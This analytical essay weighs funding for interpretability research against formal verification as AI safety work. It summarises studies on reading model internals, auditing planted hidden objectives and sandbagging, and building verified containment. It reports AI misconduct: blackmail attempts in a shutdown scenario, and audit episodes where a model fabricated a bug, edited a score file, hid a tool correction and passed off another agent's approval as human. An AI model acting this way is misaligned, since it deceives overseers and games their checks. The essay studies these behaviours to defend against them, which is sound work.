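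Circuit tracing links features into chains of cause and effect. For the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", a trace might lead from champagne to France to Paris. Researchers can test the trace by suppressing the France feature and checking whether "Paris" becomes less likely. The circuits are often too large to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that one earlier method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. A newer method works on commercial models, but it gives clean results only for one prompt at a time and does not fully explain attention.

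A probe tests for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. She collects a model's activations while it reads, for example, true and false statements, then fits a simple formula that gives one group positive scores and the other negative scores. Probes take little compute, but activations can contain information that the model never uses, so a probe that detects falsehood doesn't show that the model's answer depended on that information. Researchers also can't build a probe for a hidden aim that nobody has thought of.

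Developers can also train a network to be easier to explain by forcing most of its weights to be zero. Each unit in such a weight-sparse network has only a few connections, so the network's circuits are simpler, but it needs far more computation to match the ability of an ordinary network.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers is a different method, because it examines text rather than internal computation. OpenAI has reported that this method is weakening in its latest model.

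### Reading words that a model has not written

The most discussed result of 2026 comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation affects what the model is likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers, J, for the layer. The score of a word for an activation h is then roughly

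score = u · (J h)

where u is the pattern that the model's output stage uses for that word. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt, so the top words are those that the activation generally disposes the model to say.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" highly in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens therefore often finds concepts that the model uses, which researchers cannot establish with a probe alone.

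The researchers also tried the lens on a well-known safety test. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 ordinary runs, the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Some of the good behaviour in the ordinary runs had apparently depended on recognising a test.

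Anthropic asked outside scientists to comment, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Nanda reports that he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He is less sure about the blackmail result. Suppressing the pattern for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, so the experiment may have changed the model's behaviour partly by changing its written reasoning.

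The lens also misses a good deal. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked the model to name a famous author in the passage's language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. For routine writing, it evidently used another representation of the language that the lens did not capture. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a harmful habit just as automatic, leaving no trace in the lens. The lens can name only concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some of its lists make no sense.

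### Circuits small enough to draw

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and kept as few as one weight in a thousand. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing accuracy. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

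The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type. The model still did the task when the researchers froze every other unit at its average value, but it failed when they removed only the circuit.

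Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, a list within a list has two opening brackets and an average of 0.2, while a simple list has one and an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the average for the list within a list has fallen to 0.05, below the threshold, so the model closes it with one bracket too few. The researchers predicted this error from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

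Understanding a network at this level takes a lot of computation and researchers' time. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and study them to learn what to look for in larger networks. They also coupled a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a unit in the sparse model altered the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark. In principle, researchers could do the same for a narrow but important behaviour such as deception.

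A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that the same is not true of ordinary models. So far, the approach works best on sparse models, which nobody would deploy.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by training a fault into a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. Of the four teams that then investigated the model, three had its weights and training data. All three found the objective, using methods that included sparse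 autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

This result is encouraging for giving auditors access, but it doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data. The Jacobian lens later provided cleaner evidence on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of the model's answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared there in a version of the model without the planted objective. In his commentary, Nanda calls this very impressive, since the original search had taken many researchers some time. But he suspects that training a single quirk into a model makes it represent that subject constantly, which would make planted objectives easier to find than natural ones.

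Auditors may rule out a method because of the time it requires. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a "blue team" looked for models that a "red team" had trained to underperform on purpose. The blue team did not use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers still disagreed about how much the autoencoders would have helped.

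A larger comparison favours methods that don't look inside the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, another model with public weights. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and further training discouraged it from confessing. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, only one of which had to be right.

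| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes many forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

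Interpretability tools helped on some models. Five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that researchers had taught the behaviour through written descriptions and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, tools that had helped on other models often made the agent worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

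The agent was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the agent seldom used it, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. The sparse autoencoders were also applied to the model on only 50 general questions, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in a particular context. Human experts might get more out of the same tools, but the agent's difficulties matter because companies want to automate audits.

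The results of all these tests depend on how researchers planted the behaviour, a weakness that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. Nobody knows whether a tool that finds planted faults will also find those that arise naturally.

### What the evidence adds to a system card

In its system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic now uses interpretability mainly to investigate odd episodes that an audit has already found. In one case from the Opus 4.5 card, a tester gave the model fabricated search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in the field instead. The transcript doesn't show why, but at one point in the search results, the lens ranked "fake", "injection" and "fraud" highest, which suggests that the model had classified the results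 as an attack.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to four episodes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026:

- The model failed to find a bug in some software, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" as it wrote the word "add".
- Asked to improve a system's score, it edited the file of scores. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.
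- It replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one without telling the user. "Hiding" appeared just before the tool's answer arrived.
- It had a second agent approve an action and treated the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message.

An auditor could have caught all four by reading the transcripts closely. The lens adds evidence about whether the model had made an honest mistake. A model that reports a nonexistent bug may simply be wrong, but the lens showed the word "fake" before anything in the model's own text hinted at deception, which suggests that the model represented the bug as a fabrication. This can affect what the developer does next, since a confused model and a deceptive one need different remedies.

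The four striking examples are still anecdotes that the researchers chose, and they don't show how often "fake" appears when a model is behaving well. Nanda expects many false alarms. He thinks the lens is clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them.

False alarms matter most if a company wants to monitor everything a model does. Suppose a million transcripts include 100 in which the model deceives someone. A monitor that catches 90 of them and flags 1% of the honest transcripts will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be genuine, and staff or another model will have to sort through them all.

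Interpretability can also suggest ways to train models. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it on well-reasoned reflections, but never on better behaviour in the tasks themselves. After this training, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a test in which it had to report on work containing a fabricated bug. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also ranked higher in the lens, and suppressing the patterns for such words raised the score to 0.22. This is unusually good evidence about why a training method works, although it comes from one small model and two tests of honesty.

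### How much should anyone expect?

The best-known case for investing heavily in interpretability is Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that AI systems with enormous influence might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that people should not deploy them without understanding how they work. Developers might never detect a deceptive model from its behaviour alone, because it would behave well whenever it expected them to be watching. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years, but feared that AI would advance too fast to leave that much time. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

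Nanda has become much less hopeful about completely understanding neural networks. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In excerpts included in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says networks are too messy for anyone to understand them well enough to give robust guarantees, but that interpretability has already produced things useful for safety.

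His team changed course accordingly. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, described a move away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Researchers would instead choose a problem that matters for safety and a measurable task to stand in for it. They would try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or fitting a probe, and develop something more complicated only if those failed.

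The team had moved in this direction because of its experience. Earlier in 2025, it had found that ordinary probes detected unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a 2025 talk, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations, had worked better there than complex methods.

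One reader who commented on the team's post objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have done worse if they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. The Jacobian lens gives this objection some support. It came from research into whether language models have anything like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious thought, and that research produced an auditing tool that Nanda himself wants to try on Google's Gemini models. But the lens is also simple and needs few resources, and people took it seriously partly because it was useful in audits, so it fits the team's advice quite well.

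The two camps disagree more about where current work leads than about the work itself. Anthropic's researchers do not yet claim to have reached Amodei's goal. Gurnee and colleagues say they would not be comfortable claiming that monitoring with their lens is enough, or that it would reveal every sophisticated plan.

### Evidence about aims, but no guarantee

Program-based tools compare an action or an output with a rule, so they are little help in detecting hidden aims or in judging advice and research decisions, for which nobody can write the rule. Interpretability might help when a model proposes ten sensible experiments but leaves out the one that would expose its own fault. If a lens showed "hide" or "avoid" as the model drew up its list, researchers would have a reason to look for a missing experiment. Nobody has yet shown that interpretability can catch this kind of omission, but it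 does let researchers examine the model's internals, where evidence might exist.

The evidence is incomplete, however. The Jacobian lens describes at most about a tenth of the variation in an activation. Much of the rest is probably routine and harmless, but nobody can list everything a network represents and confirm that the list contains no harmful aim. Finding no harmful aim therefore lowers suspicion but doesn't rule one out, whereas a proof rules out every violation of its specification.

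Researchers also lack a general test of whether an explanation is correct. If they suppress a feature they have labelled "France" and the model stops answering "Paris", the label may be right, or they may have damaged something else that the answer needed. Gao and colleagues admit that even their test, which freezes every unit outside a circuit, imperfectly measures whether the circuit is what the model really uses. *Compact Proofs* grades explanations more strictly, but only on tiny networks so far.

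Training can also make the tools less reliable. If developers train a model until a probe no longer flags deception, the model may have become honest, or it may still deceive but represent the deception in a way the probe cannot detect. Researchers may therefore not know that the probe needs correcting. Models can learn to get around proof checkers too, but programmers can fix a checker's flaws once they find them.

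## How should money and researchers be divided between the two?

Program-based research and interpretability reduce different risks, so most funders will want some of each. A funder deciding where to put the next £1 million or the next researcher has to compare how much extra good each field would do, both if neural networks win and if they don't. A short calculation can organise that comparison, although most of its inputs are guesses.

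### A sum over two worlds

For each field, the value of one more unit of effort is

V = Σ (p × b × s)

added up over the possible worlds. Here p is the probability of a world, b is the benefit of the extra unit in that world, and s is the share of the benefit that would not come about anyway. The product b × s is the work's counterfactual value in that world.

Suppose program-based systems have a 5% chance of winning. One more unit of program-based research is worth 10 if they win and 2 if networks dominate, while one more unit of interpretability research is worth 0 and 3 in the same two cases. Suppose also that nobody else would do any of this work, so s is 1 throughout. These numbers are made up, and only the comparison between them matters.

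- Program-based research: 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 0.5 + 1.9 = 2.4
- Interpretability: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.85

In this example, almost four-fifths of the value of program-based research (1.9 of the 2.4) comes from the scenario in which end-to-end networks win. Anyone who dismisses the field because networks will probably win is ignoring most of that value. Interpretability still ranks higher, but small changes to the inputs can reverse the order.

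| Change to the example | Program-based research | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.85 |
| Program-based systems win with probability 15% | 3.20 | 2.55 |
| Program-based systems cannot win | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Program-based research is worth 3, not 2, if networks dominate | 3.35 | 2.85 |
| If networks dominate, companies do half the program-based work anyway | 1.45 | 2.85 |
| The same, and companies also do 60% of the interpretability work | 1.45 | 1.14 |

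With the other inputs unchanged, the fields tie when 10p + 2(1 − p) = 3(1 − p), where p is the probability that program-based systems win. This gives p = 1/11, or about 9%. A funder who believes 5% and one who believes 15% would rank the fields in opposite orders, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. A funder who is certain that networks will win has to judge only what each field is worth in that world and who else would do the work.

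The field with the higher score shouldn't get everything, because the best projects usually get funded first and later ones add less. Suppose each field has 100 researchers, and the value of adding one more is inversely proportional to the number already there. With n researchers in a field, the next one is worth 240/n in program-based research and 285/n in interpretability. The best split of the 200 researchers is then about 91 in program-based research and 109 in interpretability, where one more researcher is worth about 2.6 in either field. If the value were higher in one field, moving a researcher there would do more good. Under this assumption, interpretability's 19% higher score justifies moving only about 9 researchers.

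### How many people work on each

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. The organisations it lists under interpretability have 122 staff in total. Under "provably safe AI" it lists only ARIA, with one staff member.

The second number is much too low as a measure of the field, because ARIA pays outside teams to do its research. The categories also overlap somewhat. Max Tegmark's group, for example, counts as interpretability but has also turned small networks into verified programs. The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and calls the final figures intuitive guesses.

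Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 10 to 100 people work on guaranteed-safe AI, 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering networks, and 50 to 100 on sparse dictionaries and related methods. Its interpretability entries add up to about 380 to 930 people, but this counts some people more than once because the same names appear under several entries. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

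By both estimates, interpretability has several times as many safety researchers as program-based research. If program-based research had 20 people and interpretability had 122, then under the formulas above the next researcher would be worth 12 in program-based research and 2.3 in interpretability. But neither estimate includes the many engineers who work on formal methods without calling it AI safety. If 500 of them were working on the same problems, the next program-based researcher would be worth only about 0.5.

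Reliable spending figures are scarcer. The clearest public figure for program-based work is the £59 million for the programme Dalrymple started at ARIA. Arb Research names other funders of guaranteed-safe AI, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and says roughly everyone funds sparse dictionaries. It gives no amounts, so anyone comparing philanthropic spending on the two fields has to guess.

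### Which work will companies do anyway?

Private investment is easier to measure. Five start-ups that use AI to produce machine-checked proofs have raised about $594 million between them.

About half of that went to Harmonic, which has raised $295 million, according to Inc. Russia. Harmonic began with mathematics, but its system can now verify software written in C and chip designs, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Another $70 million went to &Truth, which was founded early in 2026 and plans to release its basic libraries as open-source software, according to Kim's *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (2026).

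Pramaana Labs, which translates tax codes and clinical protocols into formal rules, raised $27 million in seed funding led by Khosla Ventures, according to Business Standard. The smallest sum, $2.2 million, went to Sequent in London, whose tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

Large companies are building expertise too. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, is now a vice president at Amazon's cloud business (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). Anthropic and OpenAI also hope to verify software with Lean, according to Metz (*After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*), who explains that AI systems learn to write better Lean through trial and error.

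Some of this progress is a by-product of mathematics. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes papers in which Axiom pairs ordinary proofs with Lean versions. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports Axiom's claim that its system, which learned from mathematical proofs, also scored well on a standard test of code verification. Metz cautions that training AI to verify code is considerably harder, because software is messier than mathematics.

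All this lowers s for anyone thinking of funding better proof-writing models. ARIA reached the same conclusion when it moved £18 million from machine learning to tooling. A charity's £1 million would probably change very little in a field where one start-up had just raised $200 million.

Some of the private money may come from people worried about AI safety. &Truth says its investors include leaders in AI safety, though it doesn't name them. Sequent's backers include Metaplanet, the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). A small donor can take these investments as given and leave the work to the companies, but someone advising all safety-minded investors can't, because some of the money would disappear if they all stopped investing and expected others to pay.

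Companies also have reasons to pay for interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches its models had caused, its leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A developer whose models have just caused security breaches clearly wants to know why they misbehaved.

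But a developer may want to understand its model without wanting outsiders to. It can use interpretability to fix faults and reassure customers, but it has less reason to publish evidence that its model is unsafe. Similarly, in verification, a company will pay for proofs about a product it sells, but it has less reason to pay for a shared proof checker or a verified sandbox that every competitor could use.

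The share of work that would happen anyway may therefore vary more within each field than between the two fields. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that networks dominate and the benefits are still 2 for program-based work and 3 for interpretability.

| Work | Benefit | Share not done anyway | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to write proofs | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Specifications and checkers for containing AI agents | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
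| Interpretability that helps a developer debug its model | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Interpretability for independent audits | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |

A funder using these numbers would choose independent audits first and containment second, and would support neither field as a whole.

### What remains when AI writes the proofs

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified core cryptographic code of Signal, a messaging app whose encryption WhatsApp also uses. The four-week project showed which parts of verification had become easy to automate and which still needed people.

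The agents first wrote Lean definitions of how a phone's processor carries out instructions and uses memory. People and models then turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million more to connect it to the compiled program, instruction by instruction.

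The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that each faulty version was insecure. Agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check. If that means 1% of the Lean code, people still had about 65,000 lines to look at.

Inc. Russia reports that another AI tool verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, while a similar job had previously taken three specialists five months. Google hasn't disclosed what Google DeepMind's proof cost, and the Signal figure is a poor guide to it because the two projects probably differed a good deal in scope.

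If proofs keep getting cheaper, the main benefit of paying for one now is having it sooner. Suppose a proof costs £1 million today and will cost £50,000 in two years. A funder who pays now spends an extra £950,000 to have the protection two years sooner. That may be worthwhile for the only barrier between an AI agent and the internet, but it is hard to justify for a program that nobody is likely to attack soon.

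Specifications are different because making proofs easier doesn't make specifications much easier to write. If a project needs three months of work on the specification and twelve on the proof, and AI cuts the proof work to three days, the project still takes just over three months, almost all of it on the specification. Eliminating the proof work entirely would save only another three days. The number of people who can state what a system must do then limits how much software gets verified.

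AI can help write specifications too, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that automating that work could give developers a false sense of security.

Early work can also speed up later work. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* says that Google DeepMind's analysis went faster because the Signal Foundation had already verified parts of the code. Google DeepMind is publishing its own specification and proof, which may help other teams. Funders should therefore favour early projects that produce reusable specifications and libraries over projects that produce only a single proof.

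Trusted checkers become more important as proofs grow. Nobody will read 6.5 million lines of Lean, so users have to rely on the kernel, the definitions of the processor, and the specification. Lean's kernel had two serious flaws in July 2026, and several competing companies depend on it. Each company would benefit from a second, independent checker but may wait for somebody else to pay for it, so funding one is a good use of charitable or public money.

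People also have to use the verified software. Inc. Russia reports that large technology companies remain cautious because verification is slow and expensive. Apple, for example, verified a cryptographic library but must update it cautiously because each audit takes so long. AI could make those audits much faster. The Signal project also avoided a common obstacle, getting people to switch to a new product, by working on the compiled form of a library they already use.

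Proofs may still disappoint customers. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws through its own tests. He sells testing, so he has an interest in saying so, but his account fits what happened to the compression library verified in Lean. A funder could pay outside attackers to test verified software, as ARIA does, and could publish what they find.

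### When one field makes the other more useful

Progress in either field can raise or lower the value of the other, but the sum treats their values as independent.

Suppose an AI agent attempts 100 harmful actions. An explicit gate between the agent and its tools blocks 80% of them, and an interpretability monitor catches half of whatever reaches it. The monitor would stop 50 actions on its own, but only 20 get past the gate, so it stops 10. The gate reduces the monitor's value by four-fifths because it already blocks 40 of the 50 actions the monitor would have stopped. When two methods work against the same harm like this, improving one reduces what the other adds.

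If safety requires both fields to succeed, however, funding one strengthens the case for funding the other. Suppose a hospital can safely use an agent only if outsiders can't hijack it and it has no harmful aims of its own. If the chance of the first condition is 50% and of the second 20%, and they are independent, the chance of both is 10%. Raising the second to 30% makes it 15%, a gain of five percentage points. If better gates had already raised the chance of the first condition to 90%, the same progress on aims would add nine points.

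The fields can also make each other's tools more practical. Suppose explicit rules could establish that 95% of a million transcripts contain no action capable of doing serious harm. A monitor that flags 1% of honest transcripts would then need to check only the remaining 50,000. It would raise about 500 false alarms instead of 10,000, few enough for a small team to investigate. The rules would not remove the need to check for misleading advice, which an agent can give without taking any action.

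Interpretability could help formal methods in return. If a monitor finds signs that an agent's planner is trying to hide something, engineers can check whether the gate is missing a rule. This would be most useful for designs like CaMeL, which assume the planner is honest.

A second layer adds less protection if the same problem can defeat both. Suppose each layer fails in 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1%. But an agent that gains control of the computer running both layers can switch both off. If this happens in 5% of attacks, making up half of each layer's failures, both layers fail in about 5.3%. Running them on separate machines could then help more than improving either one.

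The layers could share a less obvious weakness if one AI model helped write the gate's specifications and also interpreted the monitor's readings. A blind spot or hidden aim in that model would affect both. Commercial pressure could also undermine both layers, since a company in a hurry can turn off a gate and ignore a monitor, and neither research field can do much about that.

### Moving people, and speeding up AI

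Money is easier to move between fields than researchers are, because an expert in one field usually starts as a beginner in the other, even though both use mathematics and programming. Formal-methods researchers spend years learning to write specifications and structure large proofs, while interpretability researchers need experience training networks and designing experiments on them.

In the original example, someone who moves from program-based research to interpretability does more good only if she becomes at least 84% as productive as the people already there, since 2.4/2.85 is 0.84. If she manages 30% in her first year and 100% after that, she loses about 1.5 units of value in the first year and gains 0.45 in each later year, so she needs almost three and a half more years to make up the loss. If powerful AI might arrive within that time, funders should be reluctant to retrain experienced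 people and adjust the balance mainly by choosing which newcomers to support.

Skilled people may also be harder to find than money. Axiom had about 20 employees when it raised its $200 million, or $10 million per employee. A grant that pays for a formal-methods researcher might therefore draw someone away from a company, and the work she would have done there should be subtracted from the grant's benefit. A grant that trains a new researcher mostly avoids this problem.

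The sum also leaves out the harm research can do by making AI more capable. If c is the value lost through faster or more dangerous progress, the funder should compare V − c for each field. The original gap between the fields was 0.45, so a loss of 0.5 from interpretability research alone would reverse their order.

Formal proof creates this risk because a checker can score a model's attempts without human help. Training on proofs may improve a model's reasoning elsewhere, as Axiom's results in code verification suggest. Proof technology can also help attackers. According to CNA, researchers recently used Harmonic's technology to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, which set off a worldwide rush to fix them. This helped defenders because the researchers found the bugs before attackers did.

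Interpretability has a similar drawback, because understanding why a network fails at a task can help a developer make it better at that task. Goodfire says its new funding will help it design models with interpretability, and OpenAI would presumably have used its methods on its own models.

A grant does little good or harm if it funds work that would have happened anyway, such as a proof-writing model that a company would have trained without it. Repairing checkers, auditing finished models and writing specifications for containing agents probably speed up AI less than developing new training methods does, which is another reason for safety funders to prefer them. Large collections of specifications are a partial exception, because developers can use them as training exercises for models.

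### The case for giving program-based research the larger share

Supporters of program-based research can point out that the field is small and that its methods have suddenly become far more productive. A few experts who can state what a system must do can now get a proof in weeks that might once have taken years. If faster proofs doubled the field's benefit in a neural-dominated world from 2 to 4, it would beat interpretability's 2.85 as long as at least 62% of that benefit would not happen without the field's work.

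That condition is plausible for specifications, independent checkers and containment software, but much less so for proof writing, which has attracted most of the private investment. The products would also be useful against human attackers and would still work if program-based systems won. Interpretability has had several times as many safety researchers and still can't show that a model is free of harmful aims, so another hundred people might not be enough to change that.

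The argument is strongest for the next few years. AI agents are already escaping from test environments, and companies are about to verify a lot of software with whatever specifications and checkers are available. If they choose badly, others may copy their mistakes into many later systems, and the mistakes would be expensive to correct.

### The case for giving interpretability the larger share

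The first reason to fund interpretability is that some harms can't be described in a specification. If networks dominate, people will rely on them for advice, research decisions and the supervision of other networks, and a verified gate is little help with these uses. They are also where Hatfield-Dodds's objection to treating verified software as a substitute for other safety work is strongest.

Delay also harms interpretability more than it harms proof writing. A company that needs a proof in 2028 can probably buy one for less than it would pay today, but researchers may need years of practice on current models to recognise deception in the next generation. AI may automate some of that work, but a proof checker can reject a bad proof immediately, while nobody has an equally reliable test for a bad explanation of a network. Interpretability will therefore probably depend on scarce human judgement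 for longer than proof writing will.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire weakens the claim that interpretability research depends on charity. But it is a weaker argument against funding independent researchers who can test a developer's claims and publish unwelcome results. Their work is highly beneficial, and probably little of it would be done without charity.

The case for working on harms that verification can't reach is stronger for most newcomers, who have no specialist training to give up. An experienced proof engineer should usually stay in her field but move from writing proofs to specifying and testing the barriers around AI agents. A funder can support both, but would gain little by paying either person to help a well-financed start-up train its next prover.
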